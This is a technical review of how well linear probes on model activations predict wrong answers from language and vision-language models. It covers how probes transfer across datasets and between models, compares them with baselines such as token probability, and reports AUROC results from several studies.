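| Ministral 8B | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.58 |

The probe beat stated confidence in all 18 tests on factual questions, often by a wide margin. It also did well on simple sums, although stated confidence did even better for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Neither method was very useful on GSM8K.

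Stated confidence was a weak baseline here, since it performed at or near chance for several of the smaller models, and the team used only one wording to ask for it. They didn't include token probability, the baseline that Orgad and colleagues' probes failed to beat. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a transferred probe can outperform a model's stated confidence without outperforming its token probabilities.

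The study also shows that a method can beat the probe in an ordinary test but do worse in a transfer test. As a second baseline, the team trained a classifier on the text of the questions alone, using a separate model to turn them into vectors. It beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but lost to it in 17 of 18 tests on the other factual datasets. The classifier had presumably learned which kinds of trivia question are hard, and that didn't help with questions about Olympic medals.

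Increasing the number of trivia questions used for training from 160 to 48,540 made no difference on GSM8K, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the probe's failure there. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations contained some sign of the coming error, but in a different direction. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, with cities and birth years the main exception. This is informative because the directions are computed from averages, so a random starting point can't explain the differences between them.

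Timing may also be part of the explanation. A word problem takes several steps, and a probe applied only to the question cannot detect an error in a step the model hasn't taken yet. Sun and colleagues probed each step at its equals sign and did not have this difficulty.

The probe's success on simple sums is harder to interpret. Sums vary greatly in difficulty, so a probe could do well by separating small, familiar numbers from large ones, without using any signal of error. The text-only classifier did badly on sums, but it was trained on trivia, which wouldn't have required it to distinguish numbers by size. A fairer check would compare wrong and right answers among sums of the same length, as the counting test compares images with the same count.

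The trivia probe may detect how familiar the subject is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions to which a model replied that it didn't know scored lowest. Familiarity would help predict errors on any factual question, which fits the pattern in the table. It would help much less with counting, because circles are equally familiar whether there are three or nine.

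### True statements and their negations

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on six topics, such as which country a city is in. They then tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, which covered the same facts and differed only in wording.

Testing on negated statements can expose a probe that detects only that "Paris" and "France" belong together. Such a probe would work perfectly on plain statements, but it would score "Paris is not in France" as true because the sentence contains the same pair. Its AUROC on negated statements would be close to 0, and max(AUC, 1 − AUC) would turn that failure into a near-perfect score.

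Whether the probes transferred depended on the model. They failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, worked on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success, so the threshold was lenient. The trend still agrees with Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who found that directions transferred between the most pairs of datasets in their largest model.

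Bao and colleagues also report that probes trained on simple statements carry over to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to question answering. This is some of the best evidence for a signal that goes beyond one format. However, a truth probe differs from an error probe because it is trained on a list of statements labelled true or false, regardless of what the model would have answered. It may still help detect errors, since it can score an answer once the model has given it. The counting equivalent would be to show the model a picture with the statement "There are eight circles" and train a probe on whether the statement is true.

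If transfer improves with capability, poor results on the small models in the July study would not show that probes also transfer poorly in larger models. But all the models in the negation test are Llama models, and the newer ones differ from the older ones in more than size.

### One error signal or several

These results bear on two explanations of how a probe detects errors. Perhaps a model's activations contain one general signal that an answer is wrong, whatever the task. Or perhaps each skill produces its own signal, and a probe learns whichever one its training data contains. For counting there is also the duller possibility that the probe detects only crowding. The explanations predict different results:

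| Test | General signal | Counting signal | Crowding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drawn set to another | Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 |
| The same, comparing only images with equal counts | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Drawings to photographs | Well above 0.5 | Depends on the cause of the errors | Above 0.5 if crowded photographs cause more errors |
| Trivia to counting | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

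The last row would be easy to test, because VLMs also answer questions without an image. An experimenter could train a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to trivia questions and apply it to the same model's counts. If the probe clearly predicted errors there, including in the comparison at equal counts, that would be strong evidence for a general signal.

On balance, the text experiments suggest that there are several error signals, each shared by a group of related tasks. The trivia probe worked on other factual questions but failed on word problems, even though a probe trained on word problems could detect errors there. Orgad and colleagues found similar groups with a different kind of probe. Sun and colleagues' success also fits this pattern, because sums set in a story still require arithmetic.

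Pang and colleagues give a reason to think the groups could be narrow. They identified the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that their tiny model needed to count stones in an image, and those it needed to count characters in a text. In 74% of cases, the two sets shared no heads. If a model uses different parts for two kinds of counting, errors in one may not leave the same trace as errors in the other. But the language part of their model had only two layers, and larger models trained on far more varied data may use more of the same heads for both tasks.

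The main counterargument is that some probes transfer across the supposed boundaries. Trivia probes worked on simple sums, and truth probes carried over to questions. A weak general signal could exist alongside stronger specific ones, and a probe trained on one dataset would rely mostly on a specific signal because that signal predicts the training labels better. Failed transfer would then show only what that probe learned, not what another probe could have learned from the same activations.

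The idea of separate skills is a reason to look at why each counting answer was wrong. When a model miscounts identical circles on a white background, the mistake is probably in the counting itself. When it miscounts apples in a photograph, it may have missed an apple behind a leaf or counted a tomato. A probe trained on drawings might detect ordinary miscounts but not an error caused by a hidden apple. The experimenter could check this by sorting the errors on photographs by apparent cause and computing a separate AUROC for each group against the same set of correct answers.

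The text experiments suggest that a counting probe would most likely still work when colours and shapes change, lose part of its advantage on photographs, and do no better than chance on trivia. They can't be used to predict how large the loss on photographs would be.

### Training on several datasets at once

If a probe learns whatever predicts errors in its training data, more varied data should leave it fewer shortcuts to learn. Suppose a model makes more errors on crowded images in one dataset, while another dataset has as many hard sparse images as hard crowded ones. A probe trained on both would gain less from detecting crowding, so it would have to rely more on other features.

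The evidence that diverse training data helps probes transfer is indirect. Orgad and colleagues recommend such data but didn't test whether it helps. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on TriviaQA, their most varied dataset, transferred best. TriviaQA was also their largest dataset, but 2,560 questions from it worked as well as all 48,540, so size is probably not the reason. Still, TriviaQA differs from a list of cities in many ways besides variety. A proper test would train one probe on a mixture of datasets and another on a single dataset, with the same number of examples, and apply both to a dataset that neither was trained on.

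The July datasets would allow five such tests per model, each leaving out one dataset and training on the other four. The test that leaves out CountBench matters most, because it would show whether training on varied drawings helps a probe work on photographs. The four drawn sets may be too similar to help. They share a white background, a fixed object size and a grid, so training on all four cannot reduce a probe's reliance on these features.

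Mixing datasets can also introduce a new shortcut. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 33% of answers wrong on one drawn set and 8% on another, so a probe can predict errors better by recognising which set an image came from. A detector that did only this would have an AUROC of 0.69 on the four drawn sets combined. To keep the probe from learning this shortcut, experimenters can weight the training examples so that wrong and right answers count equally within each set. They should also compute AUROC separately for each set, because the shortcut would raise a pooled score.

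A user with access to the new images may not need to transfer a probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 labelled questions, using only the difference between two averages. Counting the objects in 160 photographs might therefore be enough to train a new probe, though this hasn't been tested. If Qwen3-VL-8B had the same 20% error rate as on CountBench, it would answer about 32 of them wrongly. The transferred probe would have to beat the new one to justify skipping a day of labelling. The user could compare the two on the same 160 photographs by training and testing the new probe with cross-validation.

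## Using the probe on another model

Someone who switches to new images can at least run the old probe on them and look at the results. Someone who switches to a new model may not be able to run the old probe at all. The claim that error probes work across models can refer to any of these procedures:

| Procedure | Weights needed | Labelled answers from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new probe on the new model | New model | Hundreds or more |
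| Apply the old probe to a fine-tuned or quantized version of the same model | New version | None |
| Map the new model's activations onto the old model's, then apply the old probe | Both models | None |
| Give the new model's answers to another model, and probe that one | The other model | None, but they help |

"None" again refers only to producing a score, not to checking it.

### Why the weights cannot be copied

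An activation in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers, and one in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072. A linear probe for Qwen has one weight per number, so 1,024 of Llama's numbers would have no weight.

Copying also fails between models whose activations have the same length. Suppose activations have two numbers, and model B's are the same as model A's but rotated by 90 degrees. A probe with w = (1, 0) uses only the first number as its error score:

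| Answer | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Wrong | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Right | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Right | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 |

In model A, both wrong answers score above both right ones, so the AUROC is 1. In model B, the same probe orders one of the four pairs correctly, reverses one and ties on two, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Model B's activations still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a probe needs w = (0, 1) to pick up that separation. Two models trained separately are unlikely to end up with the same axes, because their later layers can learn to undo any rotation.

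In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to detect wrong answers from one language model's activations, then applied it to another's. Across five pairs of models, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. One pair was Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations both have 4,096 numbers, so a difference in length can't fully explain the poor results.

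Transfer improved to 0.62–0.67 when the team averaged the activations of several tokens, with weights based on the distances between them, which a rotation leaves unchanged. This was about as good as a simple score based on token probability (about 0.63) and worse than semantic entropy (about 0.75). The team's full method learns which relations between layers, tokens and parts of the activation to use. During training, it repeatedly holds out one model to simulate an unseen one. The team reports that this method beats the other detectors on unseen models, but training it requires labelled answers from several models.

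### Training a new probe on each model

Training a new probe has the most evidence behind it and appears to be the only one of these procedures tested on counting. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained separate detectors for each of their four vision-language models and got usable detectors for all four. Sun and colleagues repeated their addition experiment on Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model whose architecture, training data and tokenizer differ from Gemma's. New error detectors again exceeded 90% accuracy in the later layers.

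A wider comparison from April is less encouraging. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained new linear probes on seven models from three families, using 500 trivia questions, and compared each probe with the length-adjusted probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Probe | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
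| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Token probability did better on the five larger models, even though the team reported each probe at its best layer and token position. Most of the differences are small for 500 questions. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, treating the two scores as independent, only the gaps for Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B have 95% intervals that exclude zero. (The paper's abstract gives the Pythia-6.9B gap as 0.157, but its table gives 0.101.)

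The procedure ran on every model, but on the two largest it produced a detector worse than one that needs no training. This may be partly because each probe was trained on only about 400 answers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained linear probes on 10,000 trivia answers each and got AUROCs of 0.766, 0.762 and 0.755 for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. But a procedure that works on one model can still fail on a smaller one from the same family. On medical exam questions, the probe for the smallest model scored only 0.514, which is close to chance, while the probes for the larger two scored 0.700 and 0.737.

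They also tested a stronger kind of probe. It adds a few learned vectors to the model's input, keeps the model's own weights fixed, and trains a linear probe on the resulting activations. This raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.762 to 0.856 for the 8-billion-parameter model. It beat the plain linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, all except the smallest model on medical questions. Training takes much more computation because every step runs the whole model. It took about 85 minutes on one data-centre graphics card for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia, and about 27 hours for the largest model on maths problems. The builder has to repeat this training for each new model.

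A builder also has to choose the layer again for each new model. In the April study, the best layer for a probe that reads activations before the answer was 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small, 47% through Pythia-1.4B, 25% through Pythia-6.9B and 85% through Qwen2.5-7B. The best layer may be more predictable within one model family. For probes that read activations before the answer, Mrykhin and Malykh found that the median best layer was 9 to 11 layers from the end in all three Qwen3 models, even though these have 28, 36 and 64 layers, so a builder could start searching there.

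The best token position is less clear. Roy and colleagues found that probes on several of the larger models worked better just before the reply than a few tokens into it, with p-values of 0.012 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.038 for Qwen2.5-7B. They say the Pythia-1.4B result survives a correction for seven comparisons, but the correction they name requires a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and 0.012 is above that. They also tested fixed positions rather than the last token of the exact answer, where Orgad and colleagues got their best results.

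Retraining a counting probe takes little human work, because the known counts stay valid when the model changes. The builder only has to run the new model on the old images and compute new error labels, since the new model may miscount images that the old one got right. If the new model is much better, the builder may also need harder images to get enough errors.

### Fine-tuned and quantized versions

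Fine-tuning continues training from an existing model's weights, so the new model's axes start out identical to the original's, and light fine-tuning may not move them far. Quantizing a model also keeps the axes but rounds the weights, which adds a small error ε to each activation. This changes the sum inside a linear probe by w · ε. If these changes are small compared with the differences between the answers' sums, the old probe will rank the answers almost as before.

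Earlier work gives some indirect support for reusing directions in this way. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) cites work that moved sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, between base models and their chat versions. The support is indirect because those features describe the text rather than whether the model's answer is wrong.

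To check whether the scores carry over, a user can run both versions on the same images and compare the probe's two scores for each image. This requires no labels. A rank correlation close to 1 means the probe still orders the images in nearly the same way.

But the probe can give the same scores and still mispredict the new version's errors. Alghisi and colleagues improved a model's counting by retraining only its output layer, which left the activations before that layer unchanged. An error probe applied to those activations at the end of the prompt would therefore have given every image the same score as before, including the images that the model now counted correctly, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores would have been 1.

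A probe that predicts the true count would avoid this problem, because retraining the model doesn't change how many objects are in the picture. The user can compare the probe's count with the new version's answer.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

When two models have different axes, a user can try to learn the relation between them. The user runs both models on the same inputs, saves a pair of activations for each, and fits a map from the new model's activations to the old model's:

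x_old ≈ M · x_new + c

M is a table of numbers and c is a list of offsets. The old probe can then score the mapped activation:

w · (M · x_new + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · x_new + (w · c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe for the new model, with weights Mᵀw. In the two-dimensional example, M rotates model B's activations back by 90 degrees, and Mᵀw is (0, 1), the probe that works on model B.

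Fitting the map M requires running both models on the same inputs, but it doesn't require error labels. To move a probe from Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.2-3B, M needs 2,048 × 3,072 parameters, about 6.3 million, compared with 3,073 for a new linear probe on Llama. Fitting M takes thousands of inputs rather than millions, because each input supplies 2,048 target numbers instead of one label.

A user who wants to move only one probe doesn't need to fit the whole map. They can record the old probe's score for each input and fit a linear formula that predicts this score from the new model's activation. With least squares, or with ridge regression at a fixed penalty, this gives exactly the same weights as fitting the whole map and multiplying by w. The formula has 3,073 parameters, and fitting it still requires no labels.

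Even so, mapping is useful only when labels are scarce, and they rarely are for counting tasks. Someone who still has the labelled images can train a new probe instead. Mapping would be more useful to someone who has downloaded a published probe whose training images are private.

Chen and colleagues mapped activations between smaller and larger models in the same family. They fitted maps in both directions together and penalised pairs that failed to undo each other. Averaged over eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to mapped activations from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M. The two models had the same training data, which probably made their activations easier to match.

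They also measured how much information the maps lose by starting the computation on a text in one model and finishing it in the other. Going from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 2-billion one raised the smaller model's prediction loss by 8.3%, while going the other way raised the larger model's by 39%. Using a small model's probe on a large model requires mapping the large model's activations to the small model's, which is the direction with the smaller increase in loss.

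In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested mapping between unrelated models in November. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and fitted each map on 12,800 Wikipedia passages. They then moved probes that detect whether an answer is true or whether a review is positive. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing achieved by probes trained on the target model.

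That sounds better than it is, because the target models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. If a probe with 0.97 keeps 85% of its advantage, it falls to 0.90, and the share of pairs in the wrong order rises from 3% to 10%. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also measured separation on a scale that doesn't bunch up near 1:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a standard normal curve. The fall from 0.97 to 0.90 lowers d′ from 2.66 to 1.81, so the probe keeps 68% of its d′. In the experiment, the probes moved to another model kept 65% to 79%.

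The choice of paired inputs may have limited the probes' performance. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the questions and reviews. A user moving a counting probe should fit the map on unlabelled images of the kind the probe will be used on. The two vision-language models may divide an image into different numbers of patches, but this doesn't matter if the user pairs only the activations at the end of the prompt.

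### The new model makes different errors

These experiments mostly moved probes for properties of a text, such as whether a review is positive, which don't depend on the model processing it. Errors do depend on the model, because one model may get a question wrong that another gets right. This limits how well a moved error probe can do, even with a perfect map.

Suppose two models each miscount 30 of 100 images, and 20 of those images are the same. A moved probe that perfectly detects the old model's errors flags 30 images. They include 20 of the new model's 30 wrong answers and 10 of its 70 right ones. Since it only flags or passes each answer, its AUROC is

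(1 + 20/30 − 10/70) / 2 = 0.76

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the errors of real models overlap. They asked each model 4,000 trivia questions, collected six answers to each, and recorded whether any was correct. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the models agreed on which questions they couldn't answer, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The values were 0.56 to 0.65, compared with 0.52 in the invented counting example.

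They also trained a probe on each model to predict whether it would get such a question right. When moved to another model, these probes kept 89% to 96% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own probe had. This is the closest result to a test of moving an error probe between models, but the models could reply "I don't know", and such replies made up 68% to 92% of the cases without a correct answer. The probes may therefore have detected mainly that a model would decline to answer. A model that always outputs a count never declines, so a probe on it would have no such cases to detect.

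The true-count probe is a better candidate for moving between counting models, because each image's true count should be the same for both. The user would map all nine lists of weights in a logistic probe to the new model, then compare the probe's predicted count with the new model's answer. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### Probing a second model that reads the answer

A probe can also check another model's answers while staying on the model it was trained on, so the activation axes match. The user gives the question and the other model's answer to the probe's model, called the verifier, and the probe scores the verifier's activations. The probe must read an activation after the answer, whereas the July counting probes read one before it.

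Tan and colleagues used a verifier to help detect self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. They expected this to help because different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B did so, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat the same error. They trained one probe on the answering model and one on the verifier, both to predict the answering model's errors, and combined the scores:

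score = (1 − λ) · s_own + λ · s_verifier

λ was chosen on validation data. The table shows AUROCs for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations reached 0.825.

| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
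| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Even the smaller verifiers did almost as well as the answering model's own probe. With the largest verifier, the best λ was 1, so the answering model's activations didn't help. Averaged over four answering models and two datasets, adding a verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When the team trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

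A large verifier may succeed because it knows the right answer rather than because it detects signs of another model's mistake. That is no drawback for the user, but it suggests a simpler alternative, P(True) with the verifier as the judge. Tan and colleagues tested P(True) only by having the answering model judge its own answers.

Their probes were trained on labelled answers from the same model they were later tested on. Other experiments show that this isn't always necessary. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports tests with five language models, in which probes trained on one model's text were also used on text from the others. Their AUROC on the other models' text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on text from the model they were trained on. Mrykhin and Malykh ran a similar test with short trivia answers from three Qwen3 models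 and Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally worked best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for each set of answers was usually the one on the largest model.

When checking counts, a verifier could get around the lack of access to the leading models' activations. A user could send a picture to a closed model, give the picture and the resulting count to an open vision-language model, and probe the open model's activations. But Mrykhin and Malykh also found that small detectors transferred worse to the answers of stronger models. A verifier that can't count reliably past six objects may be little help in checking a count of 40. The text experiments can't settle whether it would help, because a verifier can contain a fact that the answering model lacks, whereas in counting both models work from the same picture.

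### How the baselines change from model to model

Token probability, P(True) and repeated sampling need no retraining for a new model, but how well they detect errors can change a lot. The table gives AUROCs from Tan and colleagues on TriviaQA. In each cell, the first figure is for errors that vary between samples and the second is for self-consistent errors.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 12B |
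|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.85 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.80 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.45 | 0.91 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.45 |
| New probe on each model | 0.93 / 0.79 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.82 |

Token probability's score varied most between models, falling from 0.86 on Mistral 12B to 0.65 on Qwen2.5 14B for errors that vary between samples. The scores for P(True) and semantic entropy changed much less. The probes' scores did too, but only because the team trained a new probe for each model.

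Stated confidence did poorly on both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Deng, Fang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of about 0.53 on each, across seven tasks that included trivia, maths and programming. Semantic entropy averaged about 0.70 on the same two models. Stated confidence has done much better on other models. For example, Kumaran and colleagues measured 0.74 for Gemma 3 27B.

A user who changes models therefore also has to retest the baselines. The same labelled images can be used for this and to train a new probe, as long as the user holds some out of training.
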